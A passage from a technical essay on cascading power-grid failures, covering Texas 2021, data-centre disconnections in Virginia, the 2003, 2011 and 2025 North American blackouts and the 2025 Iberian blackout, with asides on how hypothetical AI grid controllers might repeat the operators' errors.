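On this estimate, power losses at gas facilities account for about 6% of the power station failures, even if load shedding caused all of those losses. The estimate assumes that every missing unit of gas mattered equally, and it averages over 13 days, although ERCOT's load shedding began only on the eighth day. The share was presumably higher after that. But the timing suggests that the cold caused most of the failures. *Nearly One Year Later*, by the state's oil and gas association (TXOGA), cites a FERC finding that 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had already failed or lost output by 14 February, the day before load shedding began.

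A small loop can still grow. If each megawatt of load shedding stops a further g megawatts of generation, an initial shortage D becomes

total shortage = D / (1 − g)

A shortage of 10,000 MW grows to about 11,100 MW at g = 0.1 and to 20,000 MW at g = 0.5. These values of g are illustrations, not measurements from Texas. Keeping the power on at gas facilities brings g close to zero and takes only a small part of the grid's output.

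Burst pipes and power cuts also lowered water pressure, and authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to water pumping stations and nursing homes, so the failure there passed from gas to electricity to water.

Human operators ordered the load shedding, and utilities carried it out according to their own plans. An AI controller choosing which circuits to disconnect could make the same mistake. If its objective were to cut off as few homes as possible, it might start with circuits that supply industrial sites, including gas plants. This would be another case of an objective that omits a physical limit. The controller's data would show demand falling as intended, but the lost generation would appear hours later and in another company's records.

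Some of the weaknesses have since lessened. According to a FERC and NERC review of the bitter cold in early 2026, better preparation and power transfers between regions helped avoid planned blackouts (Howland, 2026, *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*). When fewer power stations fail, operators need to shed less load, so the loop is less likely to start. Transfers are less of a safeguard for Texas, which could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW in 2021.

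Neither improvement determines which circuits utilities would cut in another emergency. Texas addressed that with a 2021 law requiring state regulators to designate critical gas facilities.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

Data centres depend on the grid, and they are now so large that the grid also depends on how they behave. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line against lightning failed in northern Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Circuit breakers correctly disconnected the line. Most short circuits on overhead lines are brief, so breakers normally reconnect a line automatically to test whether the fault has cleared. This time, the breakers at each end of the line tried to reconnect it three times, and failed each time.

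The first fault and the failed attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies to get them through such dips, and the type of supply affects how quickly they return to the grid. A battery system takes over instantly and normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. A rotary system uses a spinning flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to reconnect the load to the grid by hand. Some data centres also switched to backup power if they detected a set number of dips in a set time, typically three in a minute, and stayed on it until somebody switched them back.

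About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts roughly 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations, each of which lost between 2 and 85 MW. As with the fleet of small batteries, N-1 security gives little protection against many small losses at once.

The counting rule was another latch. It makes sense for one building, because three dips in a minute suggest that the grid is in trouble and diesel is safer. But the utility's routine attempts to restore a line also triggered the switch to diesel. Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong, but that the industry copied the same designs from campus to campus and nobody coordinated them with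 the grid's own protection.

The effect on the grid was mild. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it.

NERC traces the data centres' disconnection to equipment settings and fixed rules, though the sites may also have been running AI software. An AI controller could make the same decision if it managed a site's energy use and chose between grid and backup power. It might learn to switch to backup whenever the voltage was unsteady, particularly if its training penalised interruptions to computing and ignored the effect on the grid. Sites run by different companies could switch at the same time if they bought the same controller.

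### The second wave of July 2026

Another event of about 1,500 MW followed on 17 February 2025. The largest so far came on 22 July 2026, when part of a conductor pulled loose from a line in northern Virginia, probably because of badly tightened bolts. The relays again worked correctly. Wharton (2026) reports in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, written for the regional grid operator PJM, that about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. This loss of demand was larger than the sudden loss of supply that continental Europe plans for.

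This time, data centres disconnected in two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW of demand. The grid's voltage then rose, and just over a minute later the second wave removed another 1,099 MW. Together the two waves slightly exceed the reported total, perhaps because some demand had returned in between. PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage caused by the first. If that is right, the data centres' own protection created the condition that made more of them disconnect.

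Another possible explanation is that new voltage dips set off the second wave, or at least contributed to it, when breakers tried to reconnect the faulty line. A timeline from Dominion, the local utility, puts those attempts at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, and the second wave at 07:57:40. The first wave had also come within seconds of failed attempts to reconnect the line. Dominion's findings are preliminary, and voltage records from individual data centres should be able to settle the question.

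The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM's operators corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. A PJM executive nevertheless told a planning meeting that "this type of operation is unsustainable" (PJM, 2026). The official accounts again point to the sites' protection settings and do not mention an AI controller.

### Rules for staying connected

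Regulators are now trying to make data centres ride through disturbances, or stay connected while the voltage or frequency is briefly abnormal. Texas has required this since 1 August 2026. FERC has ordered NERC to file the first mandatory standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals in November.

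NERC's first phase was due to cover connection requirements and the data that planners need to model these sites. The minimum ride-through requirements should follow in 2027. PJM's proposal goes further and would require computing sites of 50 MW or more to ride through disturbances from 16 January 2027, with an extra year for existing sites. PJM (2026) believes that such rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of these sites and expects to add as much as 30,000 MW more by 2030.

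Savalia points out that riding through a disturbance lets it reach further into a building than current designs allow, and that some existing equipment cannot ride through at all. The rules therefore move some risk from the grid back to the data centres. They are useful for AI controllers because they limit when a site may disconnect, whether a relay, a person or a learned program makes the decision. They would not cover a controller that cut a site's demand for another reason, such as moving its computing jobs to another region.

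### How often damage comes back

| Case | Path | What returned to the first network |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2019 | Electricity to rail, water, hospitals and industry | No known harm |
| Texas, 2021 | Electricity to gas to electricity | Less fuel for power stations during a shortage |
| Virginia, 2024 | Electricity to data centres to electricity | High voltage and frequency, which operators corrected |
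| Virginia, July 2026 | Electricity to data centres to electricity, then to more data centres | High voltage, which probably drove off more data centres |

Texas is the only firm example in the table of a full loop, in which damage returns to the network where it began and causes further failures there. The July 2026 case may not qualify, because it is still uncertain why more customers disconnected. The high voltage also tripped some of the grid's capacitor banks, but this was a designed correction that helped lower the voltage, so it doesn't count as a further failure. Italy in 2003 does not qualify because telecoms failed only after the grid had collapsed. Full loops therefore seem much rarer than one-way damage, and none of these cases resembles the total collapse in the 2010 model.

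In both Texas and Virginia, a protective action passed the damage back to the power grid. Load shedding cut power to the gas plants, and backup systems took the data centres off the grid. Each action worked as intended for the network it protected. We can again infer that an AI controller with authority over protective actions deserves more scrutiny than one that only adjusts output, even if it uses that authority only once a year.

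The official record may also miss some loops, because most investigators have authority over only one sector. Ofgem notes that it has no formal powers outside energy, so the rail regulator had to examine the trains separately. In Virginia, NERC had to learn about the counting rule from the data centres' owners, who were not subject to its standards.

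## Blackouts that began with a wrong picture of the grid

Grid operators can miss a cascade while it is happening because they can't observe the grid directly. They rely on SCADA measurements, alarms and contingency analysis, which simulates whether the grid could withstand the loss of any single component (N-1 security). An error in any of these can lead competent operators to give a harmful command or fail to give a necessary one.

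Investigators found errors like this behind three large North American blackouts, in 2003, 2011 and 2025. No official account lists an AI controller as a cause, but such a controller would probably have depended on the same measurements, models and alarms.

### Silent alarms in Ohio, 2003

At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working. The operators were not alerted that it had stopped, so the lack of alarms would have seemed normal even if the grid was failing. The grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, according to BTW Media's summary of the official chronology.

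At 15:05:41, a 345-kilovolt line touched a tree and tripped. By 15:41, two more had also hit trees and tripped. All three were carrying less than their rated load, but the relays correctly disconnected them because the trees had caused short circuits. The power moved to smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which became overloaded and began to fail.

FirstEnergy's operators could have discovered the danger without alarms by running a contingency analysis, but they did not. FERC and NERC (2012) list this failure among the parallels between the 2003 blackout and a later one in the Southwest. The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should have provided a second check, but it was monitoring important lines with outdated data and could not tell that the grid had lost its N-1 security. FirstEnergy had also taken four or five capacitor banks out of service for inspection. These banks support the voltage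 around Cleveland and Akron, but the company had never classed them as critical, so it did not tell its neighbours they were out of service.

At 16:05:57, another 345-kilovolt line, from Sammis to Star, tripped with no fault on it. Its relay was of a type that detects short circuits by calculating

ratio = voltage / current

and disconnects the line when the ratio falls too low. A short circuit pulls the voltage down and drives the current up, so the ratio drops sharply. A heavy overload on a weak grid has a milder version of the same effect. If the voltage falls by 10% and the current rises by 50%, the ratio falls by 40%. Some of these relays also act as a backup for faults beyond the far end of their own line. They have to trip at a higher ratio, which makes them more likely to mistake an overload for a fault.

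Relays made this mistake on many lines across Ohio and Michigan. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded, in a passage that FERC and NERC quote, that the relay settings "greatly expanded and accelerated" the cascade, though it did not blame the relays for starting the blackout. Once they were tripping lines that quickly, neither operators nor automatic systems could contain the cascade.

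According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), the blackout interrupted 61,800 MW of demand in eight states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The last chance to stop the cascade came before the Sammis–Star line tripped. Alison Silverstein, one of the leaders of the investigation, said the blackout would have remained "a local Ohio problem" if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Disconnecting that much demand would itself have caused a large blackout, but one only about a fortieth the size of the one that followed. FirstEnergy's operators did not know what they had lost, so they had no reason to order it.

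### A skipped step in Arizona, 2011

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a technician was isolating a bank of capacitors at the North Gila substation in Arizona. He had gone through the steps with a control-room operator, repeating each one aloud. After finishing step 6, he wrote the time on the line for step 8, so he went on to step 9. Step 8 would have given the current a path around the capacitors. Because he had skipped it, the switch he opened was still carrying current. An arc grew across the switch until it joined two of the line's three conductors, and at 15:27:39 relays disconnected the 500-kilovolt line from Hassayampa to North Gila.

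The line had been carrying about 1,400 MW west towards San Diego. It had tripped several times before, most recently that July, without causing a cascade. This time the grid was not N-1 secure. About three-quarters of the power moved to a route down the coast past the San Onofre nuclear plant, and the rest flowed through smaller networks in the desert between the two routes.

One of these smaller networks belonged to the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility east of San Diego. Its contingency analysis had shown 44 minutes earlier that if either of two transformers in the Coachella Valley failed, the other would overload and trip. The software had no audible alarm for this, and the operator did not open the only page that showed the result.

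When the Arizona line tripped, the load on both transformers jumped to 130% of normal. That exceeded their relays' 127% limit, and the relays disconnected both within 40 seconds. More equipment failed over the next ten minutes, and each loss put more current on the coastal route. An automatic scheme was set to cut that route if the current stayed above 8,000 amps.

| Time | What tripped | Current on the coastal route afterwards |
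|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Arizona line | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28:16 | The two Coachella Valley transformers | 6,600 amps |
| 15:32:10 | A third transformer, at Ramon | About 7,200 amps, after a peak of 7,800 |
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers near Yuma | 7,400 amps |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a small power station | 7,800 amps |
| 15:37:55 | A line in the Imperial Irrigation District | 8,400 amps |
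| 15:37:58 | Generators in Mexico | 9,500 amps |
| 15:38:02 | The line between the District and San Diego | 8,700 amps |
| 15:38:21 | The coastal route itself | None |

San Diego, the Mexican state of Baja California and the Yuma area were then cut off together from the rest of the grid with far too little generation, and they lost power within 17 seconds. The blackout affected about 2.7 million customers. The utilities' figures add up to roughly 7,800 MW of lost demand.

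No control room could see everything that was going wrong. The Imperial Irrigation District could see its transformers overloading but not that the Arizona line had tripped, and the California ISO could see the current rising on the coastal route but not the District's transformers. Arizona Public Service, which ran the line, did not yet have working contingency analysis software. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency with lines in the same desert, had lost its own contingency analysis an hour and a half earlier and had not told anyone.

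The regional coordinator noticed that the transformers had tripped, but Arizona Public Service had told it that the line would be back within minutes, and the coordinator's operator was waiting for that. The estimate was wrong because the voltages at the two ends of the line were 72 degrees out of phase, and the equipment would not reconnect the line above 60 degrees. Reducing the phase difference enough to reconnect it would have meant shifting about 1,800 MW of generation from Arizona to southern California. Arizona Public Service could not measure the phase difference until it had energised the line from one end.

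The California ISO wrongly believed that it had 30 minutes to bring the coastal route back within its normal limit. At 15:35 it called up a small power station that took 20 minutes to start, but nobody was watching the 8,000-amp limit.

The best time to prevent the cascade was before the technician's mistake. If the District had run more of its own power stations that afternoon, it might have kept both transformers in service. FERC and NERC doubt that the operator would have started extra generation even if he had seen the warning, because the District's practice was to wait until the first transformer failed. That would have left enough time on most days that summer, but not on at least two, including 8 September.

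Operators could probably still have saved San Diego at about 15:35. Its utility estimated that it could have cut off 240 MW of demand in two to two and a half minutes, but no one told it to. The limit of 8,000 amps corresponds to 3,100 MW, so 240 MW is worth about

240 × 8,000 / 3,100 ≈ 620 amps

Subtracting 620 amps from the final current of 8,700 leaves about 8,080, still slightly above the limit. Shedding about 300 MW would have brought the current below it. This estimate is rough because it assumes nothing else would have changed.

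At the same rate, FirstEnergy would have needed about 15 minutes to shed 1,500 MW in 2003. It therefore probably had to decide by about 15:50 for the cuts to help, although a utility that could cut off several areas at once would have had longer.

### A planned outage in Wyoming, 2025

Operators in Ohio and California failed to act, whereas an operator in Wyoming gave the command that started the cascade, after checking that it was safe.

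Wyoming generates about twelve times as much energy as it uses, and two 500-kilovolt lines from the Aeolus substation carry away much of the surplus. The utility PacifiCorp planned to take one of them, the line to Clover, out of service for maintenance at 08:00 on 13 November 2025. Studies the day before had found no problem. But no crew was available until noon, and by then the forecast for wind power was more than 1,000 MW higher than at 08:00.

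An automatic safeguard would disconnect wind farms if either of the two lines failed. PacifiCorp's staff did not want it to act when they opened the line on purpose, because workers would then have to reset equipment at the wind farms by hand. They followed the company's manual and raised the power flow at which the safeguard would respond, which disabled it under that day's conditions.

They then ran the contingency analysis several times, and it reported no violations. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), the final report by the western grid's reliability body and its national counterpart, traces this to errors in how PacifiCorp had set up the software. The simulation predicted that the voltage at Aeolus would fall to 450 kilovolts, low enough to count as a violation, but nobody had enabled the low-voltage alarm when the company first connected the equipment in 2020.

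The real voltage would fall much further than that. The software had no proper limit on reactive power for 43% of the generators in the model, so it let them supply as much as the calculation needed to hold up the voltage, which was more than the real machines could produce.

Two regional coordinators, SPP West and RC West, were also monitoring the grid. SPP West could not see whether the safeguard was on and assumed that it was, so its analysis found nothing wrong. RC West's analysis correctly showed that voltages would be very low if the Clover line was lost. In some runs it found no stable solution, which can be a sign of voltage collapse.

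RC West's staff did not trust it because the program had failed to find a solution about 64 times in that area over the previous two months, and each time a separate study had found no real problem. They also did not know that PacifiCorp had turned off the safeguard. One small box on a display had changed from solid to empty, without an alarm. An engineer began another study, was not satisfied with the results and decided to look further.

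At 12:20, RC West called PacifiCorp, and they discussed a telecoms failure in southern Utah that was interfering with PacifiCorp's own picture of the grid. PacifiCorp said it still planned to open the line soon. RC West expected PacifiCorp to reduce wind power first, but PacifiCorp believed no reduction was necessary.

Both had some reason for what they believed. That morning, RC West had calculated that wind power should be cut by 820 MW if PacifiCorp's outage overlapped with another utility's. The other utility then finished early, and RC West told PacifiCorp that it could hold off on the cuts. The 820 MW cut was meant to relieve an overloaded line, so we can't infer from it how large a cut would have prevented the voltage collapse.

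PacifiCorp's operator opened the breaker at 12:43:34. The full flow moved to the remaining 500-kilovolt line, and the voltage at Aeolus fell to 28% of normal in about a third of a second. Relays disconnected the second line and then 13 smaller ones. Just over 0.6 seconds after the command, northeastern Wyoming and part of South Dakota had become an electrical island with about 4,500 MW of generation and 1,000 MW of demand, and the island collapsed within six seconds.

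The final figures are a loss of 4,853 MW of generation and about 1,120 MW of demand. More than 250,000 customers were affected, some for nine and a half hours. *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance Generation Data Collection Efforts* (English and Park, 2026), a presentation from the month before, gives slightly different numbers, including 4,899 MW of generation. The rest of the western grid lost about 20% more supply than its planning standard allows for, but its frequency recovered in about six minutes.

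The operator could have prevented the blackout by leaving the breaker closed. PacifiCorp could also have reduced wind power before opening it, or left the safeguard on. Once the breaker opened, no person could have acted in time.

### The last chances compared

| Blackout | What was lost | Last useful moment | Feasible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio and beyond, 2003 | 61,800 MW of demand, about 50 million people | About 15:50, some 15 minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped | Disconnect about 1,500 MW in northern Ohio |
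| Southwest, 2011 | About 7,800 MW of demand, 2.7 million customers | Before 15:27:39 to prevent the cascade, about 15:35 to save San Diego | Run more local generation beforehand, or shed about 300 MW |
| Wyoming, 2025 | 4,853 MW of generation and 1,120 MW of demand, over 250,000 customers | Just before 12:43:34 | Leave the line in service |

The figures for people and customers are not directly comparable, because a customer is usually one electric meter. FERC and NERC note that estimates of people affected are often two or three times the number of customers. On that basis, the 2003 blackout affected roughly 17 to 25 million customers.

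### What an AI controller would have known

The rest of this section is inference about how an AI controller would have performed in each control room with the data available there.

Whether an AI controller would have noticed the failures in Ohio depends on which data it received. FirstEnergy had lost its alarms but still had its measurements. A controller that read the measurements directly would have registered each lost line within seconds. One that relied on the alarms would have received none and concluded, as the operators did, that all was well. An engineer might well connect an AI system to the alarms, because they summarize thousands of readings.

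Even a well-connected controller would have had no data showing that trees had grown close to the lines, so it would have had no basis for predicting that the second and third lines would fail below their rated load. But about 45 minutes passed between the first line failure and the last moment when action could have helped, which is long enough for people to discuss and approve cutting power to part of a city. FirstEnergy needed a correct picture of the grid, and a faster controller would have added little to that.

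A faster response could have mattered more in the Southwest. The Coachella Valley transformers were only about three percentage points above their trip setting, and they held for nearly 40 seconds. An automatic controller in the Imperial Irrigation District could perhaps have kept them in service by disconnecting a little nearby demand. The flow exceeded the meters' maximum after three seconds, so the controller would have had to work with a faulty reading, although a reading stuck at its maximum would still have indicated a serious problem.

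The same controller could have read the warning 44 minutes earlier without anyone opening a page, but it might not have acted on it. The District's records would have included many days on which operators saw or could have seen the same warning, did nothing and suffered no harm. A controller trained on those records might have learned to wait for the first transformer to fail, as the operators did.

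In the Southwest blackout, a fast automatic action also made things worse. At 15:37:58, a scheme protecting one transformer in the District shut down 432 MW of generation in Mexico. This was a sensible way to relieve the transformer, but it also removed power that San Diego needed and raised the current on the coastal route from 8,400 to 9,500 amps. In a simulation by FERC and NERC, disconnecting only the line to the District would have lowered the current to about 7,730 amps, and San Diego would probably have kept its power. The scheme followed fixed rules, but an AI controller with data only from the District's network could have done the same just as quickly.

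A mistake also gave the operators about four more minutes to save San Diego. The District had meant to set the relay on the Ramon transformer to trip at 120% of normal load but had set it at 207%. At the intended setting, the relay would have tripped almost at once.

An AI controller in PacifiCorp's control room would probably have opened the line. The contingency analysis showed no violations, and the AI would have been instructed to carry out the maintenance plan if the grid was secure. It might have noticed the 450 kilovolts if it had read the predicted voltages instead of waiting for an alarm, but even that prediction was too optimistic. A more capable AI could not have deduced the generators' real limits from a model that left them out, although it might have noticed that the generators were producing implausible amounts of reactive power.

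Acting faster would not have helped. The second line tripped less than four-tenths of a second after the breaker opened, so only a safeguard that was already armed could have responded. There was no emergency before the breaker opened, and a controller that cleared its maintenance list faster than people do would only have left RC West's engineer less time to find the problem.

RC West's position is the most instructive for anyone designing such a controller, because its software was right. Suppose that an AI system had learned from the 64 earlier warnings, all of them false. A simple rule for estimating the chance that the next one is real is

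(real warnings + 1) / (all warnings + 2) = 1 / 66 ≈ 1.5%

A controller that only sorted warnings into real and false would have dismissed this one, as the staff did, but one that weighed the possible harm should have asked for a delay. With a 1.5% chance of a blackout, postponing the work is worthwhile if a blackout would do more than 66 times as much harm as the delay. Putting off maintenance for a few hours does very little harm compared with cutting off 250,000 customers.

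Three organisations had also analysed the same grid at nearly the same time, and nobody acted on the fact that one had reached a different answer from the other two. WECC and NERC now recommend cautious decisions when such results conflict. A controller with access to all three analyses could have followed a simple rule of leaving the line in service until someone had explained the difference. But the results differed only because RC West's model did not share PacifiCorp's errors. If all three organisations had used the same AI system, with the same model of the generators, they might all have concluded that opening the line was safe.

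## The 2025 Iberian blackout and protections that acted together

The operators in Ohio, California and Wyoming misjudged the state of the whole grid. Protection relays respond only to local conditions, so many relays can each operate as set and together bring down a grid. Something like this happened on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m.

More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE. The panel found no single root cause, and its briefing on the final report (*Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026) called the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

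### Two oscillations and the side effects of stopping them

Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW that morning, and solar and wind output was normal for the season. Between 12:03 and 12:08, power and voltage across the peninsula oscillated about 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this oscillation to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. A slower one followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with one cycle every five seconds, as large regions of the European grid oscillated against one another.

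Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol. They cut Spain's exports, reconnected transmission lines inside Spain and switched the direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power flow. The oscillations died away, but the voltage rose because the lines were now carrying less power. A line both produces and absorbs reactive power:

reactive power added by a line = b × V² − x × I²

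Here V is the voltage, I is the current, and b and x depend on the line's construction. A typical 400-kilovolt line 100 kilometres long produces about 57 megavars of reactive power and absorbs about the same amount when it carries 550 MW. If the flow halves, absorption falls by three-quarters to about 14 megavars, so the line adds a net 43 megavars to the grid and pushes the voltage up. Reconnecting a line has a similar effect, because the same power then spreads over more lines.

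Operators can lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. But they had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and in Spain they had to reconnect each one manually. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and notes that rapid switching can outpace the software operators use to check its effects.

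The voltage did not look alarming at that point. The oscillations had subsided, and the 400-kilovolt grid was operating below 420 kilovolts, the normal upper limit in most of Europe.

### Plants that did not respond to voltage

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output:

reactive power absorbed = r × power generated

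The ratio r stays the same whatever the voltage. If r is 0.2, a plant generating 100 MW absorbs 20 megavars. If its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10, even if the voltage is already too high. Spanish rules required this arrangement, so a plant could follow them and still make a voltage problem worse.

The operator gave large conventional power stations targets for reactive power, and the rules required them to meet those targets at least 75% of the time. The panel found that several fell short. The rules did not specify how quickly a station had to respond, and they set no penalty for failing to comply.

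The rules also left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore legally come within five kilovolts of the voltage at which any plant was allowed to disconnect, and for some plants there was no margin at all.

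### From rising voltage to separation

Voltages began to rise at 12:32:00. Over the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and, as they did, absorbed less reactive power. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW by reducing output or disconnecting. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off at high voltage. The panel could not explain all of these changes.

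| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of wind and solar power with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
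| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected, and the link to Morocco had already gone |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting power, disconnected |

Load shedding started automatically but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

The three main losses add up to 2,010 MW, well within the sudden loss that continental Europe plans for. But the grid could not replace the voltage control it lost at the same time. The blackout happened even though the operators' calculations had shown the grid to be N-1 secure all morning, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

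### Why each disconnection led to more

Losing a power station often lowers the voltage nearby. In Spain it did the opposite, because the plants had been absorbing reactive power. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes the result as a fast positive feedback:

1. The voltage at a plant passes its relay's limit, and the relay disconnects the plant.
2. The reactive power that the plant was absorbing stays on the grid.
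3. Some of the lines that carried the plant's output carry less, so they absorb less reactive power too.
4. The voltage rises at other plants, and their relays disconnect them.

Whether such a loop dies out depends on how closely the relays' settings are bunched together. Suppose each disconnection raises the voltage by d kilovolts, and n plants have settings within each kilovolt above the present level. Each disconnection then causes on average

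λ = n × d

more, which is the same λ as in the branching models. If d is 0.5 and there is one plant per kilovolt, λ is 0.5 and the disconnections soon stop. With four plants per kilovolt, λ is 2 and they multiply until few plants are left. No relay has to change for this to happen, so checking plants one at a time would not reveal the danger, as with Germany's solar panels.

These numbers are only an illustration, but the timing in Spain looks like a feedback loop gaining strength. The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came only about one second after the second.

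Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning machinery would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, because the plants disconnected too quickly.

### Relays that followed the rules and relays that tripped early

The panel identified at least ten cases in which plants disconnected when the applicable requirements called for them to stay connected, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). Some relays had voltage limits below the required level. Others tripped instantly, when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation adds that some relays measured voltage away from the plant's grid connection point. The voltage inside a plant's own network can be too high even when it is acceptable at the connection point.

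A relay that disconnected a plant above its required 435 or 440 kilovolts protected the plant as the rules allowed, but its effect on the voltage was just as harmful as that of a relay that tripped below that level.

It is impossible to say how many disconnections belong in each group, because the panel could not establish the cause of most of them. The owners of many plants told it they had no fault recordings. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that clocks at different sites did not match well enough to fix the exact order of events. When the first line at Badajoz disconnected, for example, an instrument showed 435.4 kilovolts, just above one of the legal limits, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that the loss of generation may already have affected that reading.

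Collector substations, which gather the output of several wind or solar plants, made matters worse. They often belong to a separate company and have their own relays. EPRI notes that overvoltage relays disconnected many of these substations during the cascade. A single relay could therefore disconnect several plants at once, including plants whose own settings were correct.

Correcting the settings of the relays that tripped early would probably have helped, because each plant that stayed connected would have kept absorbing reactive power. But this is an inference, and with a legal margin of five kilovolts or less, correct settings alone might only have delayed the collapse.

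### What the panel recommended

The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). They are voluntary, and the panel will not monitor whether anyone follows them. The main ones match the gaps closely:

| Weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Renewable plants ignored the voltage | Make plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible |
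| Operators switched reactors manually | Switch them automatically |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts | Keep the grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, as elsewhere in Europe |
| Output changed too abruptly | Smooth out fast changes |
| Relays disconnected plants too early | Check their settings against the needs of the grid |
| Rooftop solar panels switched off | Require new designs to tolerate brief high voltage |

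The panel also wants operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection, including those on ordinary days. EPRI reports that overvoltage had frequently disconnected generation and demand in Spain before the blackout. Each could have exposed a bad setting while the consequences were still small.

None of this requires new technology. Damián Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, told reporters that the industry had been able to control voltage for decades and that the type of generation was not the problem (Science Media Centre Spain, *Final blackout report by European operators*, 2026).

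### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, blames the generators. The company argues in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that the plants whose loss set off the collapse disconnected while the voltage was still within legal limits. It also says that conventional power stations failed to absorb the reactive power they should have. Red Eléctrica had planned the day assuming that every plant would meet its obligations, and it maintains that its own reactors and capacitors worked correctly.

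The generators' association, Aelec, blames Red Eléctrica, saying the operator was responsible for providing enough voltage control. In June 2026 Aelec's president, Marina Serrano, said that Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with less conventional spinning generation than on any other day of the year, despite earlier warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). EPRI's review partly supports this. It found that the number of scheduled power stations able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, and that one had become unavailable the night before and was not replaced. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the generators in the dispute, paid for the review, although EPRI says its findings are independent and assign no blame.

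Spain's government found fault with both the grid operator and the utilities. Its energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said too few thermal power stations were running, as Reuters' *Miscalculation by Spanish power grid operator REE led to massive blackout* (2025) reports. She also criticised "improper" disconnections by the utilities, according to Argus Media's *TSO error, generation loss led to blackout* (2025).

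The two main accounts are compatible, since Red Eléctrica may have scheduled too few stations and some of those it scheduled may have underperformed. The panel's findings support both criticisms. They also weaken Red Eléctrica's defence of its reactors because, even if none were broken, 42% of their capacity was out of service when the voltage began to climb. The panel had no mandate to assign liability. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* shows that its members included an expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, though experts from two unaffected grid operators led it.

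The CNMC is now deciding liability. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's for last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). In early December 2026 it was preparing the first proposed fines, which are for minor infringements. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) gives their limit as €600,000. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counts three "very serious" cases, including those against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

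### North Macedonia, 18 May 2025

Twenty days after the Iberian blackout, high voltage also blacked out North Macedonia, but the problem developed much more slowly. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) describes a grid that had been running above its voltage limits for weeks. Lightly loaded lines pushed the voltage up on spring nights, when demand was low. From mid-April, the voltage exceeded even the short-term limit of 440 kilovolts almost every day, and on the night of the blackout it approached 450 kilovolts at several substations.

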